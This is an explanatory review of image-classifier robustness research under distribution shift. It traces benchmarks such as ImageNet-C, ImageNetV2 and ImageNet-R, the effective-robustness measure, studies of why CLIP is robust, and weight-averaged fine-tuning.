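# Where distribution-shift robustness researchers went after foundation models arrived

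## What distribution-shift robustness research was, and who did it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cow" or "lighthouse". Developers train it on labelled photographs and test it on others held back from training. For most of the 2010s, they usually used ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes and a test set from the same source. A model's standard accuracy is the share of that test set it labels correctly. High standard accuracy is good evidence that a model will do well on similar pictures, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will do well on other kinds.

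Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used or tested on. For example, most photographs of cows have grass in them, so a classifier can earn a high score by treating green pasture as a sign of "cow". Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) describe this shortcut in *Natural Adversarial Examples*. The shortcut fails on a photograph of a cow on a beach. A model's accuracy on a test set of such unfamiliar pictures is its shifted accuracy, and "robustness" in this literature means, roughly, that shifted accuracy stays high.

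A synthetic shift is one that a researcher makes with software, for example by adding fog or blur to the pasture photograph. Synthetic shifts are easy to make, and researchers can control their strength exactly. The beach photograph is a natural shift, because nobody altered the image and it differs in where and how somebody took it. Between 2019 and 2021, much of the field's debate was about whether a model that stays accurate on images with added fog also stays accurate on the beach photograph.

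Many of the people in that argument worked in Berkeley, Stanford or Tübingen. At the University of California, Berkeley, Benjamin Recht, Ludwig Schmidt, Rebecca Roelofs, Vaishaal Shankar and Rohan Taori rebuilt old test sets and measured hundreds of models on them, while Dan Hendrycks, often with Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song, built new test sets and training methods. Percy Liang's group at Stanford, which included Pang Wei Koh, Shiori Sagawa and Aditi Raghunathan, studied shifts that arise in applications such as satellite imagery and wildlife monitoring, which its WILDS benchmark covers. In Tübingen, Robert Geirhos, Matthias Bethge, Wieland Brendel and colleagues compared neural networks with human vision and argued that ImageNet classifiers rely on texture, whereas people rely on shape.

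### How the test sets came about

In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) used algorithms to damage ImageNet's test photographs, creating ImageNet-C. It has 15 types of corruption in four families: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital damage such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of the test set. They asked researchers not to train on these corruptions, because earlier work had found that a network trained on one kind of blur does not learn to handle other kinds. They supplied four extra corruption types for tuning.

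Fog hides an object more thoroughly than a change of brightness does, so raw error rates for different corruptions are hard to average. The benchmark therefore divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^f = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

Here $E_{s,c}^f$ is the error rate of model $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error, and lower is better. AlexNet scores 100% by construction, and ResNet-50, then widely used, scored 76.7%. Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a version that first subtracts each model's error on clean images, to measure only the error that corruption adds. On that measure ResNet-50 scored 105.0%, slightly worse than AlexNet. Years of better architectures had raised accuracy on both clean and corrupted images,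 but corruption still added about as much error as before.

Researchers had been competing on the same ImageNet test images for almost a decade when Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built ImageNetV2 to find out whether the winning models had merely adapted to those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), they repeated the process used to collect the original images. They took photographs from Flickr with upload dates close to those of the originals, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick out the ones that showed a given class from grids of 48 candidates. An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it. The researchers then sampled ten images per class with selection frequencies like those of the old test set, which gave them 10,000 new images that should have been about as hard as the old ones.

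Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points all the same. Yet the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the new scores followed the old ones along a nearly straight line (in percent):

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \mathrm{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2$$

A slope above 1 is evidence against the theory that models had adapted to the test set. If they had, the later, more heavily tuned models should have gained less on the new images than on the original ones, but they gained more. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder in some way they could not identify. The size of the drop depended heavily on how they selected the images. When they chose the images that workers had picked most often, average accuracy was 2.1 points higher than on the original test set; when they matched the original selection frequencies, it was 11.8 points lower. Logan Engstrom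 and colleagues later traced part of the drop to statistical bias in the matching and estimated that the corrected drop was 3.6%. The linear relationship between accuracy on the original and new images held in every version that Recht and colleagues built, and later work relied on it more than on the drop.

To make ImageNet-A difficult for image classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues kept only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified. They downloaded 81,413 photographs of dragonflies, for instance, and 8,925 remained after this filter. They thinned these to 1,452 for variety, then chose 80 by hand. The finished set holds 7,500 unaltered photographs in 200 classes. The graduate students who built it could label about 90% of them correctly, while DenseNet-121, a network not used in the filtering, classified around 2% correctly.

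*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 images of paintings, embroidery, origami, tattoos, toys and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet had left such images out because its annotators were told to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings. Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for phrases like "lighthouse cartoon", then had Mechanical Turk workers filter the results and graduate students check them again. A standard ResNet-50 mislabels 7.9% of ordinary photographs of these classes and 63.9% of the renditions.

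### What the purpose-built methods gained

Most methods people tried on these tests were forms of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images so that the model learns to ignore the alterations. For example, the Tübingen researchers made Stylized ImageNet by repainting training photographs in the styles of artworks, so that texture was no longer a useful clue. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that training a ResNet-50 on both ordinary and stylized images reduced its mean corruption error from 76.7% to 69.3%.

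AugMix, which Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, introduced, uses humbler ingredients. It sends a training image through three random chains, each made of one to three simple operations such as rotating it or reducing its number of colour levels. It then blends the three results with random weights and blends that mixture with the original. Long chains of operations tend to wreck an image, and the blending keeps it recognisable. The method also changes the training objective to

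$$\mathcal{L}(p_{\text{orig}}, y) + \lambda\, \mathrm{JS}(p_{\text{orig}};\, p_{\text{augmix1}};\, p_{\text{augmix2}})$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the ordinary penalty for predicting something other than the correct label $y$, and the $p$ terms are the model's predicted probabilities for the original image and for two blended copies. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, grows as those three predictions drift apart, and $\lambda$ sets how much that counts. In short, the model pays a price for changing its answer when only the surface of the picture has changed. Hendrycks and colleagues removed every operation that overlapped with ImageNet-C, then measured a fall in mean corruption error from 80.6% to 68.4%, with a small improvement on clean images as well. (Their untreated ResNet-50 starts from 80.6% where the ImageNet-C paper has 76.7%, so the gains of AugMix and of Stylized ImageNet in these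 two papers do not compare directly.)

DeepAugment came with ImageNet-R. It feeds each training picture through a second neural network, one built for image compression or for sharpening, while randomly damaging that network's weights and internal signals. What comes out is a distorted picture in which the object is still visible. The error rates that Hendrycks and colleagues report for ImageNet-R allow a comparison with other remedies:

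| Model | Error on ordinary photographs (%) | Error on ImageNet-R (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 |
| with about ten times more labelled data (ImageNet-21K) | 7.0 | 62.8 |
| with AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 |
| with DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 |
| with DeepAugment and AugMix | 8.0 | 53.2 |
| ResNet-152, a larger network | 6.8 | 58.7 |

So a clever way of distorting the training images cut error by ten points, while ten times more labelled data cut it by one. The large exception was another network, whose error on ImageNet-R fell from 57.5% to 24.2% after training on about a billion Instagram pictures with their hashtags, a far bigger gain than any augmentation gave. Hendrycks and colleagues set this result aside, arguing that Instagram is full of artistic renditions, so ImageNet-R might not be a shift at all for such a model. The objection is fair, but they could not settle it without seeing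 the training images. It mattered much more once models trained on the open web became common.

### Effective robustness

By 2020, many papers had presented methods that raised accuracy on some shifted test set. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, pointed out that such a gain may have nothing to do with robustness, because a model that improves on ordinary images usually improves on shifted ones too. In their hypothetical example, model A has 80% standard accuracy and 75% shifted accuracy, while model B has 90% and 76%. A ranking by shifted accuracy puts B first by one point, but A seems more robust because its accuracy drops by only 5 points under the shift, compared with 14 for B.

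Their remedy is to ask what shifted accuracy one would expect from a model given its standard accuracy, and to count only the excess. Write $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ for the standard accuracy of a model $f$, $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ for its shifted accuracy, and $\beta(x)$ for the shifted accuracy typical of models whose standard accuracy is $x$. Effective robustness is then

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

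To obtain $\beta$, Taori and colleagues plotted shifted accuracy against standard accuracy for models trained without any robustness technique. They stretched both scales near 0% and 100% and fitted a straight line. A model on the line has $\rho = 0$, and a model above it has $\rho > 0$ because its shifted accuracy is higher than expected from its standard accuracy.

The example of A and B comes without a baseline, so the following values are invented: suppose $\beta(80\%) = 69\%$ and $\beta(90\%) = 80\%$, which is about where the ImageNetV2 line would put them. Then

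- $\rho(A) = 75 - 69 = +6$ points
- $\rho(B) = 76 - 80 = -4$ points

and the order now agrees with intuition.

The measure has a loophole. A technique can lift a model above the line by making it worse at everything, provided that standard accuracy falls far enough. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, which compares a treated model $f'$ with the untreated model $f$ it came from:

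$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

If A had been produced by applying a robustness technique to B, effective robustness would have risen by ten points, but $\tau = 75 - 76 = -1$, so the technique would have lowered accuracy on the shifted images by one point. A useful technique has to score above zero on both measures. The same problem occurred in practice with adversarial training, which trains a model on images with tiny changes calculated to mislead it. On a test of consistency between neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 models among them had an average relative robustness of −8.5 points.

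### What 204 models showed

Using these definitions, Taori and colleagues tested 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 conditions, a testbed about a hundred times larger than earlier ones. By their count, 78 were standard models, 86 used some robustness technique and 30 were trained on much more data, which leaves ten unexplained. The synthetic conditions included corruptions like those in ImageNet-C, stylized images and adversarial changes. The seven natural shifts were ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, two collections of video frames, two tests of consistency between frames, and ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in deliberately odd poses and places.

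Robustness to synthetic shifts seldom carried over to natural ones. Across the non-standard models, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial changes. The correlation with corruption robustness was higher on the two collections of video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52, but no single synthetic test consistently predicted robustness to natural shifts. Most techniques designed for robustness left models about as accurate under natural shifts as their accuracy on the standard test set would predict.

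Accuracy on ImageNet-A followed an unusual pattern. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 used to filter the dataset scored close to chance. Above that level, each additional percentage point of standard accuracy came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. Images selected because one network misclassifies them seem to be hard mainly for networks of that generation.

Only training on larger and more diverse data helped on several natural shifts, and it helped little. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes instead of 1,000 gained 2.1 points of effective robustness, networks trained on a billion Instagram images gained 1.5, and one trained on 300 million images from an internal Google collection gained 1.1. In the last case, the drop from ImageNet to ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another network trained on the same Google images gained nothing ($\rho = -0.23$), which suggested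 that quantity alone was a poor explanation. A further experiment also counted against it. Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set to as little as a thirty-second of its size, and separately cut the number of classes. Accuracy fell each time, but the models moved down the same line. The researchers suspected that the diversity or quality of the labels mattered, but noted that they had tried only datasets smaller than ImageNet. Three years later, in the course slides *Distribution shift, multimodal models*, Schmidt (2023) summarized the finding by saying that only a lot more data gives effective robustness, and that it gives only a small amount.

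*The Many Faces of Robustness* appeared at about the same time and disputed the conclusion about synthetic tests. Hendrycks and colleagues found that augmentation clearly helped on ImageNet-R, and that every technique that worked on ImageNet-C also worked on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs they had collected. They also reported where augmentation failed. Classifiers trained on North American shopfronts mislabelled 27.2% of new pictures from the same region and 56.7% of French ones, and AugMix reduced the French figure only to 55.4%. On ImageNet-R, Taori and colleagues measured 11.2 points of effective robustness for DeepAugment combined with AugMix, and up to 29.1 for models with extra data. The two papers' measurements hardly conflict. Scrambling textures during training helps when the shift is in texture or blur, but does little for a new country or a freshly collected test set. The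 papers disagreed about which of these shifts should represent the real world, which no benchmark could settle.

Taori and colleagues concluded that robustness on real images would "likely require new algorithmic ideas", because even a thousand times more training data was far from closing the gaps and larger datasets brought diminishing returns. In the conclusion they also called for a better understanding of how training data affects robustness, but in the introduction, where they first made the prediction, they called only for new algorithms and more testing on natural shifts. The prediction was reasonable given a table in which the best data-driven gain was about two points. It was also testable, and it mattered to young researchers deciding whether to invent training algorithms or study datasets.

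A year later, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied the straight line itself in *Accuracy on the Line*, a collaboration between the Berkeley researchers and Liang's group at Stanford. They trained more than 3,000 models and found the same regularity outside ImageNet, in satellite images, wildlife photographs and object pose estimation. On ImageNetV2 the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models. Changing the architecture, the training time or the amount of training data moved a model along the line but rarely off it. The researchers offered a toy explanation in which each of two classes is a round cloud of points in a high-dimensional space. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and pushes them in a random direction. For any classifier that separates the clouds with a flat boundary chosen without knowledge of that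 direction, shifted accuracy then follows standard accuracy along a line of slope $\alpha/\gamma$ (on a suitably stretched scale). The error in this prediction shrinks as the number of dimensions grows.

The line relating standard accuracy to accuracy under shift does not always hold. On slides of tumour tissue from different hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% standard accuracy had shifted accuracies anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. *Accuracy on the wrong line*, by Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), later showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can even reverse the trend, so that the better model on the standard test is the worse one under shift. Where the line does hold, anyone proposing a robustness method has to produce a model above it, and in 2021 almost no model trained on the standard data alone was above it. Miller and colleagues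 suggested that the likeliest way off the line was pretraining, which means first training a model on other, broader data. Their recent example was CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on images and text from the web. Those colleagues included Taori, Shankar and Schmidt, who had called for new algorithms the year before.

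## CLIP and the search for the cause of its robustness

OpenAI built CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) to find out whether ordinary web text could replace hand-made image labels. Language models had already learned a great deal from raw text, but most image models still depended on hand-labelled datasets like ImageNet. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million images with the text that accompanied them online. They searched for text containing any of 500,000 terms, a list that started with common words from the English Wikipedia, and kept at most 20,000 image-text pairs per term so that popular subjects would not dominate.

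### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and the other does the same for a piece of text. Each training step uses 32,768 image-text pairs. The program compares every image embedding with every text embedding, which makes about a billion comparisons, and only 32,768 of them match an image with its own text. Training raises the similarity of those true pairs and lowers the similarity of the others. Write $s_{ij}$ for the similarity of image $i$ and text $j$, multiplied by a scaling factor that the model also learns, and $N$ for the number of pairs. Training then minimises

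$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability the model gives to the right text for image $i$, and the second is the probability it gives to the right image for text $i$. This objective is a contrastive loss, which means it pulls matching items together and pushes the others apart.

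Radford and colleagues chose CLIP's training task, matching images to captions, for speed. They had first trained a network to predict each caption word by word. Predicting a caption's words regardless of order was three times as efficient, and matching was four times as efficient as that. They did almost nothing to make the model robust. Their only data augmentation was a random square crop, which alters an image far less than AugMix or DeepAugment does.

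After this training, CLIP can sort images into classes without labelled examples of them, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a lighthouse", and the text network turns each sentence into an embedding. CLIP then assigns an image to the class whose embedding is most similar to the image's. The best CLIP model labelled 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly this way, about as many as the original ResNet-50, which was trained on ImageNet's labelled images.

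### Robust until fitted to ImageNet

Radford and colleagues then tested CLIP on seven natural shifts: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet, two collections of video frames, and ImageNet Sketch, a set of black-and-white drawings. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet makes five times as many mistakes on these sets as on ImageNet's test images. CLIP reduced the gap between standard and shifted accuracy by up to 75%, and all the zero-shot CLIP models had high effective robustness. A year earlier, the best gain Taori and colleagues reported from extra data was about two points.

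CLIP may have been robust because it had never trained on ImageNet's training set, so it could not have learned patterns that hold only there. To test this, Radford and colleagues left CLIP's image network unchanged and fitted a simple classifier to its embeddings, using ImageNet's labelled training images. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that had previously taken the field roughly three years. Average accuracy under distribution shift fell slightly. The drop was largest on ImageNet-R (4.7 points), followed by ObjectNet (3.8), ImageNet Sketch (2.8) and ImageNet-A (1.9), while accuracy on the video frames hardly changed. Only ImageNetV2, whose makers had copied ImageNet's collection process, showed a clear gain.

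Fitting CLIP to ImageNet raised its standard accuracy but slightly lowered its accuracy under distribution shift. Its effective robustness almost vanished, mainly because of the rise in standard accuracy. Some of that rise must therefore have come from features peculiar to ImageNet. Even a classifier fitted to only 16 labelled ImageNet examples per class was less robust than zero-shot CLIP, though the two were equally accurate on ImageNet.

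This result also cast doubt on earlier evidence about large datasets. Researchers had usually fine-tuned their big pretrained models on ImageNet before testing or releasing them, which may have hidden the models' earlier robustness. Radford and colleagues asked the makers of several such models to check. CLIP also differed from other models in the size and variety of its data and in its use of language, so Radford and colleagues did not conclude that training on ImageNet had made the other models fragile.

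### Testing five possible causes

Several of the people who had defined effective robustness took up the question. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, included Shankar, Dave and Schmidt, three of the six researchers behind the 2020 study of 204 models. Radford and colleagues had already found that the choice and size of the network made little difference to CLIP's robustness. That left five candidates:

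- the number of training images
- the training distribution, meaning what kinds of images the set contains and in what proportions
- language supervision during training, meaning captions in place of class labels
- language at test time, meaning the sentences that describe the classes
- the contrastive loss

Fang and colleagues relied on the earlier finding that smaller training sets leave models on the same line to assess the effect of the number of images. They needed a new dataset to test the role of captions, because nobody had a large collection of images with both ImageNet labels and original captions. Many ImageNet pictures came from Flickr, so the researchers used old lists of web addresses to recover the titles, descriptions and tags that photographers had written. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, and the text includes the correct class name for 94% of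 them.

They trained one model on the images and captions with CLIP's method, and trained the same image network on the images and labels as an ordinary classifier. The classifier was much more accurate, so a fair comparison needs classifiers trained on fewer images, whose standard accuracy is close to that of the caption model:

| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet (%) | ImageNetV2 (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet Sketch (%) | ObjectNet (%) |
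|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Labels, 40% of images | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 |
| Labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |

On ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch, the caption model did no better than one would expect from the two classifiers on either side of it. On ObjectNet, it did about two points better than expected. Neither kind of model was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP.

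Half a million captions may have been too few to teach the text network anything useful, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with the text network from OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captions. They kept it fixed while training a new image network. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 31.5% to 38.3%, but effective robustness did not improve.

In the next experiment, Fang and colleagues did the reverse, keeping the web images but removing most of the language. They used YFCC-15M, about 15 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions, on which CLIP does become more robust than ImageNet models. They started from a network trained on the images alone with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of an image. They then searched the captions for the names of ImageNet classes, kept the 1.7 million images whose text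 matched exactly one class, and trained the network on those labels.

| Training on YFCC-15M | ImageNet (%) | Average under shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with all captions | 37.9 | 19.9 |
| SimCLR, then labels from matching words | 35.7 | 18.8 |

The two models had similar effective robustness, although the second used no language model and a label for only 11% of the images.

The last two candidates, the wording of class descriptions and contrastive training, also explained little of CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues tried more than a hundred wordings, including sentences padded with random words. Some raised effective robustness, but only by lowering accuracy, and mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect. Networks trained on ImageNet images with various contrastive methods, including SimCLR's successor, had little or no effective robustness.

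Fang and colleagues concluded that the training distribution was the main cause of CLIP's robustness. They thought language had helped indirectly, by letting OpenAI train on varied images that nobody had sorted into classes. Their experiments give good evidence that captions and contrastive losses are not sufficient causes, at least at this scale. The evidence for the training distribution is weaker because it rests on the difference between YFCC and ImageNet, and the researchers did not vary diversity itself or identify which images mattered. They also could not experiment on OpenAI's private training set, and their own models had much lower standard accuracy than CLIP.

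### Why mixing sources does not add up their robustness

If varied images make models robust, pooling every available source should help. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in *Quality Not Quantity* at the University of Washington, again with Schmidt. They trained CLIP models separately on image-text pairs from six sources: Flickr (the YFCC set), Wikipedia, Reddit, Shutterstock (a stock-photo site), web pages (the Conceptual Captions set) and LAION (a public collection drawn from a web crawl). Each source supplied 5 to 15 million pairs.

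No source was best on every test. Shutterstock gave the highest accuracy on sketches and Reddit the most effective robustness on ObjectNet, while LAION, Conceptual Captions and Shutterstock led on ImageNet-R. On ImageNetV2 all six sources followed nearly the same line, so a test on that dataset alone would not have shown these differences.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained models on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and these fell on a line between the lines for the two sources. Using all 30 million pairs could raise accuracy but did not move the line. Changing the proportions of the two sources moved it smoothly from one source's line to the other's. Models trained on an equal mixture of all six sources were less robust on each shift than models trained on the best single source for that shift.

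Their mathematical explanation uses a simplified problem with two classes. Each dataset has a direction $\theta$ along which its two classes differ, and training on the dataset produces a classifier that points roughly the same way. Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the directions of the standard and shifted test sets, and let $r_1$ and $r_2$ measure how clearly the classes stand out from the noise in each. On a suitably stretched scale, shifted accuracy follows standard accuracy along a line with

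$$\text{slope} = \frac{r_2\cos(\theta_2,\theta)}{r_1\cos(\theta_1,\theta)}$$

where $\cos(\theta_1,\theta)$ is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The number of training examples affects both accuracies equally, so it cancels out, and so does the noise that a training method adds. Only the direction of the training data changes the slope. Pooling two datasets averages their directions, which gives a slope between the two.

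Suppose, for example, that the standard and shifted test sets are equally noisy and their directions are 60° apart. A training source aligned with the standard set has a slope of $\cos 60°/\cos 0° = 0.50$. A source turned 20° towards the shifted set has a slope of $\cos 40°/\cos 20° \approx 0.82$. An equal mixture of the two sources points 10° away from the standard set and has a slope of $\cos 50°/\cos 10° \approx 0.65$. More data from the mixture will not raise its slope to 0.82.

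Real networks are not simple linear classifiers, but the experimental results are consistent with the theoretical model. The theory also points to filtering as a better use of a noisy source. Nguyen and colleagues proved that using a more robust model to filter the training examples makes the resulting classifier more robust, though no more robust than the filtering model. LAION's makers had done something similar when they used CLIP to discard pairs whose image and text matched poorly.

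These findings complicate the word "diverse" in Fang and colleagues' conclusion. Adding sources made the data more varied in an obvious sense but diluted the best source, so variety alone does not make a training set good. A mixture may still be a reasonable compromise for someone who cares about all the shifts, since no source is best on all of them.

### The dispute over captions and loss functions

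In *Caption Supervision Enables Robust Learners* (2022), Feuer, Joshi and Hegde of New York University argued that Fang and colleagues had dismissed the loss function too quickly. They trained ordinary classifiers on labels found by searching captions for class names, and compared them with CLIP-style models trained on the same datasets. The classifiers were sometimes more robust when trained on LAION or Conceptual Captions, but always less robust when trained on YFCC.

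The YFCC result seems to contradict Fang and colleagues, whose classifier nearly equalled CLIP on that dataset. A likely reason is that their network had first trained on all the YFCC images with SimCLR, whereas a classifier trained only on images with matching captions never uses the rest. If so, the training method matters partly because it determines how much of the data a model can use.

Feuer and colleagues also distrusted conclusions drawn from low-accuracy models, and built CaptionNet, a collection with only 100 classes, so that smaller datasets could produce accurate models. Some of their results appear below. The number after each slash is the average over four natural shifts.

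| Training data | Images | CLIP-style, standard / shifted (%) | Classifier, standard / shifted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 124,000 | 57.4 / 21.7 | 80.1 / 33.3 |
| LAION, matching images | 454,000 | 40.2 / 24.4 | learned nothing |
| ImageNet, OpenImages and LAION | 713,000 | 53.0 / 29.6 | 83.3 / 54.6 |

(OpenImages is another collection with human labels.) In the last row, the classifier beats the CLIP-style model by 25 points under shift, but it also leads by 30 points on the standard test, so this comparison cannot separate robustness from accuracy. The classifier's own gains are more informative. Training on the extra images raised its standard accuracy by only 3 points but its accuracy under shift by 21. These figures support Fang and colleagues on the importance of data, and they support Feuer and colleagues in that the extra images did not help the two losses equally.

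The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Feuer and colleagues also thought that captions help mainly by selecting and labelling images. Unlike the other group, they held that the loss and the filtering method can change robustness a great deal, and that lines fitted to weak models may mislead when the loss changes. They also pointed to a 2022 study by Shibani Santurkar, Taori, Liang and others, which found that captions do help models transfer to new tasks when the dataset is large and the captions are descriptive and consistent.

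Later experiments varied the images more directly. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP models on datasets of similar size but different mixtures of photographs, clip art, paintings, infographics and drawings. Models trained almost entirely on photographs recognised 19.5% of test sketches. Adding all the other styles except sketches raised this to 30.1%, and including sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%. Training on more styles therefore improves accuracy on a style missing from the training data, though less than adding examples of that style does.

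More variety did not always help. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some classes and tested on sketches of others, accuracy was 28.1%, slightly lower than with no sketches. They suspected that the model had learned to associate sketches with the classes it had seen in that style. Replacing those sketches with ones of classes outside the test raised accuracy to 36.9%. These experiments give the most specific account so far of what a good training distribution contains, although they used at most about 10 million images.

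Kempf and colleagues also trained ordinary classifiers on the same mixtures. The classifiers became more robust as styles were added, but CLIP stayed ahead throughout, contrary to what Fang and colleagues had found. Kempf and colleagues suggested that richer captions explain the difference, citing *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), among others. Wen and colleagues found that more descriptive captions help, but they measured robustness to class imbalance, which is how well a model performs when some classes have far more training examples than others. This is different from robustness to distribution shift, so their result supports the explanation only indirectly.

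Schmidt returned to the question in *Data or Language Supervision* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which reached the opposite answer. The team trained CLIP and DINO, which uses images alone, on the same 10 million images with the same architecture, then fitted simple classifiers to both. CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNetV2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. Captions helped greatly with fine distinctions, such as telling car models apart (74.7% against 54.1%), but not with robustness. This was a weak test of robustness, however, because Nguyen and colleagues' six sources had given similar results on ImageNetV2, and fitting a classifier to ImageNet had removed most of the original CLIP's advantage.

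*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (October 2026) suggests that the way language enters training matters too. In its experiments, matching images to descriptions of their classes raised standard accuracy more reliably, while passing image features through a fixed block from a language model helped more against misleading surface cues and severe image damage. Neither result concerns web-scale pretraining, but both provide some evidence that language can contribute more than access to more images.

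Few of these researchers would now dispute that the training images account for most of CLIP's advantage. They still disagree about whether captions add a smaller benefit when the images are the same, and about how far results from 10 or 15 million images apply to models trained on hundreds of millions. They also only partly understand what makes one image collection better than another.

### Consequences for robustness algorithms in 2022

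By 2022, these results meant that a new training algorithm tested only on ImageNet had to compete with CLIP, which had gained far more robustness from other data with almost no augmentation. Researchers comparing two algorithms also had to train them on the same images, because otherwise the data might explain any difference in robustness. Taori and colleagues' prediction that progress would need new algorithmic ideas looked partly right. OpenAI did need an efficient way to learn from unsorted web images, but the robustness seems to have come mainly from the images.

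Algorithms still mattered after these results. Radford and colleagues had left open how to adapt a pretrained model to a task without losing its advantage under shift, and people still work on this problem. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) penalizes complexity while fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, and reports better accuracy on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets. The results also did not cover every application. Zero-shot CLIP was weak on satellite images and on detecting tumours in lymph nodes, and a hospital cannot collect 400 million varied scans from the web.

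Fang and colleagues urged researchers to put more effort into dataset design. Universities could afford this work. OpenAI had used 592 graphics processors for 18 days to train its largest ResNet version of CLIP, whereas Nguyen and colleagues trained each of their models on eight processors. The amount of data did not seem to change effective robustness, so Nguyen and colleagues could compare data sources with small models and expect the ranking to hold for large ones.

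## Ludwig Schmidt's group: from testing classifiers to building training sets

Ludwig Schmidt was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley with Benjamin Recht and Moritz Hardt, and later started a research group at the University of Washington. In 2021 the group began working on how to fine-tune CLIP without losing its robustness, a problem the model's makers had left open. The group found a good algorithm within months, then spent most of the next five years on training data.

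### Averaging the weights of fine-tuned models

A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, proposed averaging the weights of CLIP before and after fine-tuning:

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

Here $\theta_0$ stands for the weights of the zero-shot model, $\theta_1$ for the weights after fine-tuning, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. The researchers named the method WiSE-FT, for "weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning", and recommend $\alpha = 0.5$ to users who know little about the shift they will face. The result is a single network of the original size, so running it takes no extra compute.

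| CLIP model | ImageNet (%) | Average over five natural shifts (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 76.6 | 73.4 |
| Fine-tuned (all layers) | 86.2 | 68.6 |
| WiSE-FT, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 86.8 | 76.9 |

The averaged model beat both of the models it was made from on both measures. Averaging two networks that started training from different random weights gives a network no better than chance, but CLIP and its fine-tuned copy share a starting point, and accuracy stays high all along the straight line between their weights. Wortsman and colleagues could only partly explain the gain. If fine-tuning changes just the last layer, averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs, and the more confident model tends to determine the prediction when they disagree. The fine-tuned model was more confident on ImageNet and the zero-shot model was more confident under distribution shift, so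 the more accurate model usually determined the prediction in each setting.

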